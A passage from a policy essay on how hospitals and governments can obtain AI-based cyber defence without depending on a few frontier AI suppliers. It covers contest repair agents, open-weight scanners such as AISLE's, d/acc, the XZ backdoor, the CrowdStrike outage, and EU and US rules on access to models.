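The headline numbers make the patches look more dependable than they were. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI repair agents the inputs that caused the crashes. Reviewers then read the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 20 of one agent's 53 and 26 of the other's 57 were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, while others changed what the program did or introduced new flaws. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so newer models would probably do better, but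 a hospital still should not let such a tool change its software without human review.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues, though some were not security problems or had already been fixed.

### From contest code to usable tools

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that, more than six months after the contest, all seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them, even though the code had been published. The teams had designed them for a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down, and Atlantis alone needed more than 20 cloud machines. Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, built a free framework, also called OSS-CRS, to run such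 systems locally and limit their spending on language models, which can otherwise exceed $1,000 an hour. Using the framework, Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity, in eight projects.

OSS-CRS joined the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in April (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). By Woeste's count, the winning team has since used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, nine of which now have fixes. FuzzingBrain, another system from the contest, has found 62 vulnerabilities. Maintainers have patched 36 of these, or 58%, compared with about 3% of the findings Anthropic had made public in its open-source ledger by November. But Anthropic had far more findings, and fewer reports are easier for maintainers to handle. The contest's organisers also had specialists reproduce each bug before telling the maintainers.

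Most of the tools still depend on the leading AI firms for their models. Teams mostly used closed models, paid for with credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and only one team deployed an open-weight model that it had adapted. If those firms cut off access, users would keep the code but need another model. Open-weight models have improved greatly since August 2025 and could probably replace the closed ones, but Zhang and colleagues propose a separate contest track to test how well this works.

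### AISLE's challenge to Mythos

AISLE, a security company in Prague, argues that defenders can already manage without the leading laboratories' best models. It sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in showing that Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, is replaceable. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported testing small, cheap models on two flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. One let an outsider take over a FreeBSD server. The other was the subtler OpenBSD flaw that antirez used to argue that weak models can't replace strong ones.

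All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including an open-weight one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort concluded that the advantage comes from the system around the model, which decides where to look and checks the model's findings.

The models had a lot of help. Fort gave them the function that contained the flaw, often with a hint about what to consider, and acknowledged that the results were therefore an upper limit on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search. Many also raised false alarms. When Fort tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, only GPT-OSS-120b called it safe in all three runs.

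Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, tested the objection in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find a vulnerability. In 80 attempts, no model gave a fully correct answer, though some came close. Three of the five were leading closed models, so the test shows how much harder the task is without help, rather than a weakness specific to open models.

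AISLE replied with a free scanner called nano-analyzer, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. The scanner prompts a model to write a security briefing on a file, then to look for flaws, and then to try to disprove each finding over several more rounds. Fort ran it on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without specifying where to look. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the test runs cost less than $100 in total.

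| Test | What the models received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The flawed function, often with hints | All 8 found the FreeBSD flaw and 1 fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No fully correct answer from 5 models in 80 attempts |
| Fort, nano-analyzer | The whole file, a briefing and repeated checks | Three open-weight models found the FreeBSD flaw in 6 of 9 runs |

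The reply is good evidence that cheap models can find real flaws in a large system, since nobody could have given them hints about flaws that were still unknown. But the kernel scan used GPT-5.4-nano, a closed OpenAI model. Fort tested open-weight models only on files already known to contain flaws, and doesn't report that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw. An outsider, clearbluejar, then ran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files (*System Over Model, Tested*). At first, both seemed to miss the known flaw.

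A user of such models should therefore scan more than once. If a model has a two-in-three chance of finding a flaw on each run, and the runs are independent, three runs will find it 96% of the time. If the chance is one in three, they will find it 70% of the time. Repetition helps much less when a flaw is beyond the model's abilities.

AISLE's full product has a stronger record than its free scanner. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, lists more than 200 publicly recorded vulnerabilities that it found, including 20 of the 23 that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed in three releases from September 2025 to April 2026. Fort doesn't say which model found which flaw, so the record can't show what open-weight models alone would achieve. AISLE is also a supplier itself. Its version that runs on a customer's own hardware without an internet connection would keep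 working if AISLE withdrew, but would gradually become outdated.

Mythos Preview's lead was clearer in writing exploits. Anthropic reports that it turned Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times in a test where Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Fort accepts that small models may not match this, but argues that defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws. However, exploits also help defenders decide which flaws to fix first when there are many.

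The dispute matters less now than it did in April because GLM-5.3, a much larger open-weight model, made comparable skills available to anyone in September. A defender who wants a model that no supplier can withdraw no longer has to choose a small one, though a hospital may need to share or rent the hardware to run the larger model.

### The case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for deliberately favouring this kind of defence. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls the idea "d/acc". The "acc" stands for accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological progress, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

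Buterin argues that some technologies make attack easier and others make defence easier. People can stay safe and free without a powerful ruler where defence is easy, as in Switzerland's mountains, but where attack is easy they need a strong protector, who may then dominate them. He therefore wants inventors and funders to favour technologies that help people protect themselves without anyone having to decide who deserves protection, such as vaccines, better ventilation, formal verification and secure hardware. By this reasoning, relying on a few AI firms to protect everyone is dangerous even if the firms mean well, because they may come to dominate the people they protect.

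Buterin does not expect such technologies to always be enough. The follow-up *d/acc: one year later* (2025) considers what to do if very powerful AI arrives before the defences are ready. It discusses legal liability and, if that proves too weak, a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Such a cut would require far more central coordination than anything else in the proposal.

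### Attackers, staff and volunteers

Some defensive technologies also help attackers. Backups and memory-safe languages barely help them, but anyone can download and use an open-weight model that finds flaws. Varian's model of a contest between a defender and an attacker shows why this matters. It compares the two sides by the ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of success. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower, but the defender has to make the greatest effort it can if its ratio is higher.

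Suppose security is worth 100 to a hospital, a break-in is worth 20 to an attacker, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. The hospital's ratio of cost to value is 0.01 and the attacker's is 0.05, so the attacker gives up. If AI lowers only the attacker's cost to 0.1, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.005 and the hospital is at a disadvantage. If AI lowers both costs to 0.1, the attacker gives up again. Open models could lower both costs, but much of the hospital's cost is staff time for testing and installing patches, which a model reduces far less than it reduces the work of an attack.

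Nobody can take back a published model, so this objection applies mainly to future releases. An open-weight model that could break into well-defended networks would probably help attackers before it helped an average hospital defend itself.

The most serious obstacle for a small hospital is the shortage of staff. A free model is little use if nobody there can run it, judge its findings or fix the problems. Twenty hospitals that each need a quarter of a specialist's time could jointly employ five specialists. This would be a central team, but it would answer to the hospitals and couldn't easily use their dependence against them.

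Volunteers who maintain important code face a similar shortage, and attackers have exploited it. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan had spent more than two years helping its overworked maintainer, gained the right to publish new versions and hidden a back door in one. Test versions of several Linux systems already contained the back door. The code was open, so Freund could investigate without anyone's permission, but the project's heavy dependence on one volunteer had let the attacker get that far.

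AI adds to these volunteers' work. The curl project closed its paid bug-reporting programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Chin and colleagues. Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD* describes maintainers of widely used projects as "drowning in reports", and its team tries to send only high-severity or critical bugs. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, it would produce 350 false reports. Ten companies running similar scans and forwarding everything could send 3,500. Many organisations can search for bugs, but someone has to combine and check their results before they reach the maintainers.

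### When shared suppliers fail together

Central suppliers can also harm their customers by accident. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. The software tried to read data that was not there, and because it ran in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could observe.

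Using more suppliers makes such a widespread failure less likely, but does not necessarily reduce the average number of failures. Suppose 100 hospitals use one supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of sending out an update that disables all its customers. On average, one hospital fails per year, but all 100 fail at once, so ambulances have nowhere to go. If ten equally careful suppliers each serve ten hospitals, the average is the same. The chance that some hospitals fail rises to about 10% a year, but the chance that all fail together is negligible if the suppliers' mistakes are independent.

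Smaller suppliers may also be less careful. If each of the ten had a 3% chance a year of a disastrous update, three hospitals would fail each year on average. Whether splitting the market is worth this depends on how much worse it is to lose every hospital at once than to lose a few more over time.

Decentralised control does not guarantee variety. If every hospital ran its own copy of one open-weight model, nobody could switch them all off, but they would all tend to miss the same flaws. Semgrep found that Claude Opus 4.6 and the Qwen model it tested did well on opposite cases when examining whole files, and it recommends using several models. Shared open-source code can also fail everywhere at once, as nearly happened with the XZ back door.

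A supplier can limit the damage by releasing updates in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after the outage. If the faulty update had gone to 1% of the affected machines first and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But staged releases delay protection for customers outside the first stage, and attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit within hours or days. Hospitals need to be able to restore their machines quickly either way.

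### Which tasks still need a central supplier?

How far a hospital can avoid central suppliers depends on the task.

| Task | How efforts combine | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups, secure sign-in and taking systems off the internet | Often weakest link | Each organisation, now |
| Installing patches | Often weakest link | Each organisation, if it has or shares enough staff |
| Searching one's own code for familiar flaws | Total effort | Many teams with open-weight models, now |
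| Patches, safer rewrites and verified components for common software | Mostly best shot | A few skilled producers, but anyone can keep the result |
| Building repair tools and open-weight models | Mostly best shot | A few skilled producers, but anyone can keep a copy |
| Recognising attacks already seen elsewhere | Total effort | Organisations with pooled data, which members can own jointly |
| Finding the subtlest flaws before attackers do | Best shot | Teams with frontier access |
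| Testing strongly defended networks against the newest models | Best shot for a shared method, total effort for individual networks | Teams with frontier access |

A few skilled producers have to do some of the tasks, but a hospital depends on them less than this concentration suggests, because it can keep using the patches and open-weight models it already has. It still needs someone to produce the next version, so public money for maintainers and shared tools would do more for its independence than owning a model it lacks the staff to use.

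Frontier access matters most for the last two tasks, and each skill requires it only until open-weight models catch up. Few hospitals need such access themselves, since they can install the patches that software makers produce with it. But the results of testing a hospital's own network apply only to that network, and someone has to repeat the tests as it changes. A national agency or a jointly owned security team could do this for many hospitals, but it would still need a frontier developer to grant it access until an open-weight model was good enough.

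## Which rules and arrangements would limit a supplier's power?

Rules can limit what a frontier developer or its government gets from defenders who depend on it, though they can't end that dependence. In the bargaining example, a client with no alternative paid a premium of 40 over the supplier's cost. The premium falls if the client has a better outside option (O) or the supplier would lose more from a break (L). A rule can also forbid certain demands, however strong the supplier's position.

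### A second supplier and a tested fallback

A hospital can raise O by hiring a second company before it needs one. Suppose a standby contract costs 5 a year and would give the hospital protection worth 60 if its main supplier left. The main supplier's premium then falls from 40 to 10, so the hospital saves 25 after paying for the standby contract, even if it never switches.

The benefit of having a second supplier is larger in an emergency. In the earlier example, the price rose to 110 during an attack because protection was worth 200 and the alternative took a month to install. If a second company had been ready to take over that day with protection worth 120, the price would have been 50.

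An untested fallback is worth much less. If both sides think it has an even chance of working, O is 30 and the ordinary premium is 25. The hospital therefore has to rehearse the switch, for example by handing one ward's computers to the second company for a weekend each year. It also needs a contract that requires the first company to hand over its logs and detection rules in a format the second can read.

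The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to write and test exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. Hospitals fall under a more general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, which requires them to plan for disruption but contains much less about leaving a supplier.

Two suppliers can still fail for the same reason. If each has a 5% chance a year of becoming unavailable and the causes are independent, both fail in the same year about once in 400 years. If there is also a 1% chance a year that a single government order stops both, they fail together about once in 80 years. A European hospital runs this risk if both its suppliers use American models.

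The suppliers may also rely on the same cloud provider. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* cites European Commission figures showing that three non-European companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share has fallen from about 29% in 2017 to 15%. A hospital could replace an American model with a French one and still run it in an American company's data centre. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla made this point when she said that "our dependency is not primarily about AI models" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*).

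Paying two security companies is expensive for a small hospital, and putting both companies' sensors on every computer means a faulty update like CrowdStrike's could come from either one. The hospital could have each company protect half of its computers, but then neither would monitor the whole network.

### Notice and appeal

Longer notice also makes switching suppliers a more realistic alternative. A hospital that needs 30 days to install another company's sensors can switch without a gap in coverage if its supplier must give 30 days' notice, but not if the supplier can leave immediately. The access terms Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2026 did not require notice.

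However, suppliers sometimes have to act immediately. Someone who breaks into an organisation's cloud systems can take them over within hours, so a supplier that finds an intruder using a hospital's account can't leave the account open for a month.

A workable rule would treat misuse differently from other reasons for withdrawing access. A supplier with evidence of misuse could suspend access at once, but it would have to give written reasons the same day, and an independent reviewer would rule on the suspension within perhaps 72 hours. For a price dispute or a change of business strategy, the supplier would have to give full notice. In both cases it could keep monitoring the hospital's network even if it stopped staff from using the model directly. The main drawback is that some attackers would keep access longer while a supplier gathered enough evidence to satisfy the reviewer.

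A contract can't bind the supplier's government. If the US Commerce Department forbids a sale, an American company will obey even if it has promised to supply a hospital, and contract law usually excuses the company for breaking that promise. Appeals would also have to be quick, since the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

Under the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Commission and ENISA are to write a "Blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber skills by the end of 2026. It should include "contingency measures" in case a provider or a foreign authority restricts or withdraws access. These measures would help a hospital only if they named a replacement and someone had paid to keep it ready.

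### A duty to serve on equal terms

Many countries require electricity companies, railways and telephone networks to serve every customer who pays and follows the rules. The US Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, for example, barred railways from giving undue preference to particular customers. A similar duty to supply AI defence could apply to any company whose models exceed a set level of cyber skill. The company would publish its prices and security requirements and serve every defender that paid and met the requirements.

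This would raise L, because an unlawful refusal would bring a penalty. If the fine is 100 and the regulator catches 40% of such refusals, the company would lose an average of 40 by refusing, and its premium would fall from 40 to 20. Published terms would also make it harder for a company to make political demands, such as asking one health ministry to drop a regulation in return for a service that every other ministry gets at the list price.

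A rule requiring equal terms would still let a monopolist charge every hospital the same high price. Utility regulators therefore often set prices too, by estimating a company's costs and adding a permitted return on its investment. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this can lead a company to invest too much in equipment. An AI laboratory regulated this way would have a reason to buy even more compute, the advantage that is hardest for others to match. The regulator would also have to decide how much of a model's training cost to assign to cyber defence when the same model does other work, such as writing marketing emails.

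Utilities have often accepted such duties in return for an exclusive territory. Giving a supplier exclusivity would be bad for hospitals, because it would remove the competing suppliers that now hold prices down.

The most serious objection to a duty to serve is that it could give attackers dangerous capabilities. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply for a model, 50 of them are fronts for attackers, and vetting catches 90% of the fronts. Five fronts would gain access. With 100,000 applicants, the same proportion of fronts and the same vetting, 50 would, and a single one might do great damage. A company free to choose its customers can turn away anyone it doubts, but under a duty to serve it would have to justify each refusal, so more doubtful applicants would probably succeed.

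This danger is much smaller if the duty covers protection but not access to the model. The hospital needs somebody to scan its software and watch its network, and an approved company can do both without letting the hospital use the model directly. A front company that bought such a scan would mostly learn about flaws in its own systems. It could still submit a widely used program as its own to learn of unpatched flaws, so the scanning company would have to recognise shared code and report any flaws to the code's maintainers before telling the customer.

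The EU has not imposed such a duty. The Commission writes that its Blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers". Since August, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models by fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or requiring it to withdraw a model. Campus Cyber wants the EU to apply its rules in full, if necessary by restricting sales of models that fall short on transparency and security.

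The EU can use these powers to keep a model out of Europe, but not to make a company offer one there. Threatening to use them could raise L, since the EU has about 450 million potential customers. But carrying out the threat would leave European hospitals without the model, so a company might not believe the EU would do it. Laboratories can also cooperate more with governments that have less power over them. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have so far preferred testing by Britain's AISI, which has no regulatory powers.

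### Public computing power and public services

A government could also provide some of the protection itself. An agency with its own computers and an open-weight model could scan hospitals' networks every week and tell them what to fix. This would raise O even for hospitals that stayed with a private company. If 1,000 hospitals each had no alternative and the public service gave them one worth 60, each would save 30 on its private contract, for a total of 30,000. But a company would lower its price only if it believed the agency could take over its customers, so an agency with room for 50 hospitals would do little to lower prices for the other 950.

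Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This came on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The announcement does not divide the money between these purposes, so the share for services that hospitals can use is unclear.

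The EU has more to offer in computing power. By April 2026 it had 19 AI Factories, which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers, and 13 smaller regional sites, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*. The Commission aims to let defenders test, train and run models there. These centres should work well for periodic scans. Monitoring would be harder, because supercomputers that researchers book in advance are not set up for an immediate response to a hospital's alert at night.

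Public provision can shift a supplier's power from a company to the state. An agency that monitored every hospital's network might learn who works at each hospital and which patients use its online services, and a government might want that information for policing or immigration control. The government could also neglect the security of a council run by its opponents. The most skilled agencies are often part of intelligence services, as the NCSC is part of GCHQ, and intelligence services have an interest in leaving some security flaws unfixed to use against foreign targets.

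Legislation could restrict what the intelligence agency may do with the data, and hospitals could keep their telemetry and send the agency only alerts. A health body could run the service instead. These limits would make the service less effective, because an agency that sees less of each network recognises fewer attacks, and a health body would have to compete for scarce specialists. Keeping private suppliers available would also limit the state's power, because a hospital could then refuse the state's service as well as a company's.

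### Alignment with a superpower, or coordination?

Middle powers are countries with some international influence but without a superpower's resources. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an article from the British think tank Chatham House, describes two paths for them. A country can align with the United States or China and offer an AI company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, or it can coordinate with other middle powers.

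Chatham House sees some merit in aligning with one of the two superpowers, because the next big advance in cyber skills is unlikely to come from anywhere else. Close partners may also get new models earlier. Britain's AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview in April, whereas the EU's ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). AISI's expertise may explain this difference better than Britain's alliance with the United States does.

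But alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis, and Chatham House sees only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and better cyber defence. Nine days after its article appeared on 3 June, the Commerce Department's order cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else.

Alignment also requires the country to hand over data or energy now in return for access that the company's government can later forbid. A data centre on its territory may give it something to withhold in response, but patient data it has already shared does not.

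The coordination Chatham House describes would build on the network of governments that share information about AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Members would warn each other of threats, support cross-border response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. The companies have reasons to listen, because they need customers' trust and want to avoid disruption across whole systems. Countries such as Switzerland and Singapore could host private channels for emergencies.

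A bloc raises L because a company that refuses one member risks losing business from all of them. Chatham House is less clear about what the members would withhold. The network is not designed for political action, as Chatham House acknowledges, and the United States belongs to it. A company can also draw members away one at a time with separate offers. OpenAI, for instance, has offered the United Arab Emirates nationwide access to its chatbot through its international programme.

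Buying together would make the threat more concrete, but it can be slow. In 2020 the European Commission negotiated Covid-19 vaccine contracts for all EU members. It reportedly paid less per dose than Britain or the United States, but EU members vaccinated people more slowly in early 2021. A similar delay would be damaging with AI models, because open-weight models catch up with frontier models within four to seven months. The Commission has so far promised only to "explore" joint procurement of access to frontier models.

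Testing models jointly costs less than building one jointly. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Shared tests don't create a new supplier, but they help buyers judge what a model is worth (V), so that they don't overestimate it and pay too high a premium.

### What Europe has paid for

The Commission estimates that building frontier AI in Europe will take hundreds of billions of euros, only part of which can come from public budgets. The projects it has funded so far are much smaller.

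| Stage in late 2026 | European project |
|---|---|
| In use | 19 AI Factories |
| Funded | About €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity by the end of the current EU budget, including three large projects due to start in late 2026 |
| Funded | Computing time for an open model by the EUROPA consortium |
| Due by the end of 2026 | The access Blueprint, a secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence, a first campaign to repair important open-source software, and a competition for AI systems that help fix flaws |
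| Planned for 2027 | A European centre for evaluating AI models |
| Proposed or under discussion | Joint procurement, a large public investment fund, and a Cloud and AI Development Act |

A proposed EU act would sort cloud and AI suppliers into four tiers when they seek public contracts, according to Revera's *European Commission Presents Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan*. This could bring European suppliers more customers.

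The French company Mistral is Europe's best prospect for a strong model of its own. It raised €3 billion in September in a round led by Samsung. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral*, writes that the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose investors include the European Commission, co-led the round and that Luxembourg also took part. He observes that public money supports Mistral's claim to be a European alternative but also makes it politically dependent. The deal valued Mistral at over €21 billion, still well behind its American rivals (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*). In July, Meta alone was expected to invest around $125 billion this year, so €3 billion would cover less than two weeks of its spending.

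Mistral says its ML4 model will be the strongest open-weight model outside China, according to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026). The company released its latest model for download on 29 October. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) presents the release as giving companies more control over their cybersecurity. AISI's comparisons of open and closed models cover Chinese open models, so they do not show how much protection a hospital would give up by choosing Mistral. The EUROPA model is meant to work in all 24 official EU languages, but that does not guarantee it will be good at finding software flaws.

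Critics can reasonably call it wasteful for each country to build its own model. If 27 countries each spent €1 billion on a cyber model, they would have 27 weak models that probably found many of the same flaws. One joint model should be much better, but the country that hosted it could switch it off. Giving every member a copy would solve this, but a thief could then steal the model from any of 27 places. Publishing the model would also solve it, but attackers could then use it too.

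A weaker model can still be worth having as a fallback because, like a standby contract, it lowers the price of the best American service. The reduction is smaller in the emergency example: if the weaker model provides protection worth only 60, the price falls from 110 to 80. Campus Cyber, which wants more computing power for Mistral, concedes that organisations that refuse American AI to stay independent take an operational risk that is hard to justify. Paying for both the American service and a fallback is safer, but few small hospitals could afford it without public help.

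### Who should decide on access?

When the newest models are restricted, somebody has to choose which defenders get them. In 2026, the AI companies and the American executive branch both made these choices. A law could instead set the criteria and procedure for choosing.

| Who decides | Speed | Can applicants read the criteria? | Where can they appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Days or weeks | Partly | To the company |
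| The executive branch, as in June 2026 | Hours | No | To the courts, slowly |
| A body acting under a statute | Weeks, with a faster route for emergencies | Yes | To an independent panel or court |

A company knows its model and can watch for misuse, but it also has commercial reasons to prefer some customers. The executive branch has secret intelligence about attackers, which is a good reason to give it a say. The June order shows the drawback of leaving the decision to officials alone.

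Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written soon after the order, explains that Commerce fairly often sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them they need a licence for particular exports, such as chips for named Chinese buyers who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. Using this power against every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Because the government published neither the order nor its reasons, other developers could not tell whether their models were next, and some observers suspected that officials were singling out Anthropic. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and what would resolve it, but warns that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no tool except one-off private orders. A statute could therefore help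 the government as well as the companies.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes changes to the voluntary scheme that Trump created in June. The NSA's director both helps set the standard for "covered" models and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The scheme also has no public criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". Liu makes two proposals:

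1. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.
2. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

The first proposal would make the assessors independent of AI developers, since these centres' agreements restrict outside work. The assessors would be less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that such centres are meant to give objective advice, but they depend on federal support and must have a long-term relationship with their sponsoring agency. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The NSA sponsors one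 of the four centres Liu names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Assessors from a university or an allied country's institute would be more independent, though they would need security clearances.

Liu accepts that outside assessment takes time and money but considers both manageable, because the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts. If assessment added 30 days to the 30 the scheme already allows, the two months would use up 29% to 50% of the leaders' usual lead of four to seven months over open-weight models. Assessors could avoid some of this delay by working alongside the government's own testers.

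The second proposal would do more for hospitals, because a hospital chain could read the criteria and see what it had to do to qualify. Officials would also find it harder to favour a political ally. But attackers could read the criteria too and set up front companies that met them, so the vetting body would still have to check identities and monitor how members used the model.

Published criteria alone do not give a rejected hospital a right of appeal, and a president can replace an executive order in a day. A statute could require written reasons, set deadlines and let a court examine secret evidence in private. It could also let officials suspend a model immediately but make the suspension lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. Because legislators work slowly and cyber skills change within months, it would be better to set the procedure in law and let a technical body update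 the criteria, although large firms would lobby both the legislators and that body.

Even a good American statute would mainly protect the people Congress answers to. It could give a hospital in Ohio clear criteria and a fair appeal while excluding one in Lyon, whose patients cannot vote in American elections. The hospital in Lyon would still need a fallback that the US government could not switch off.
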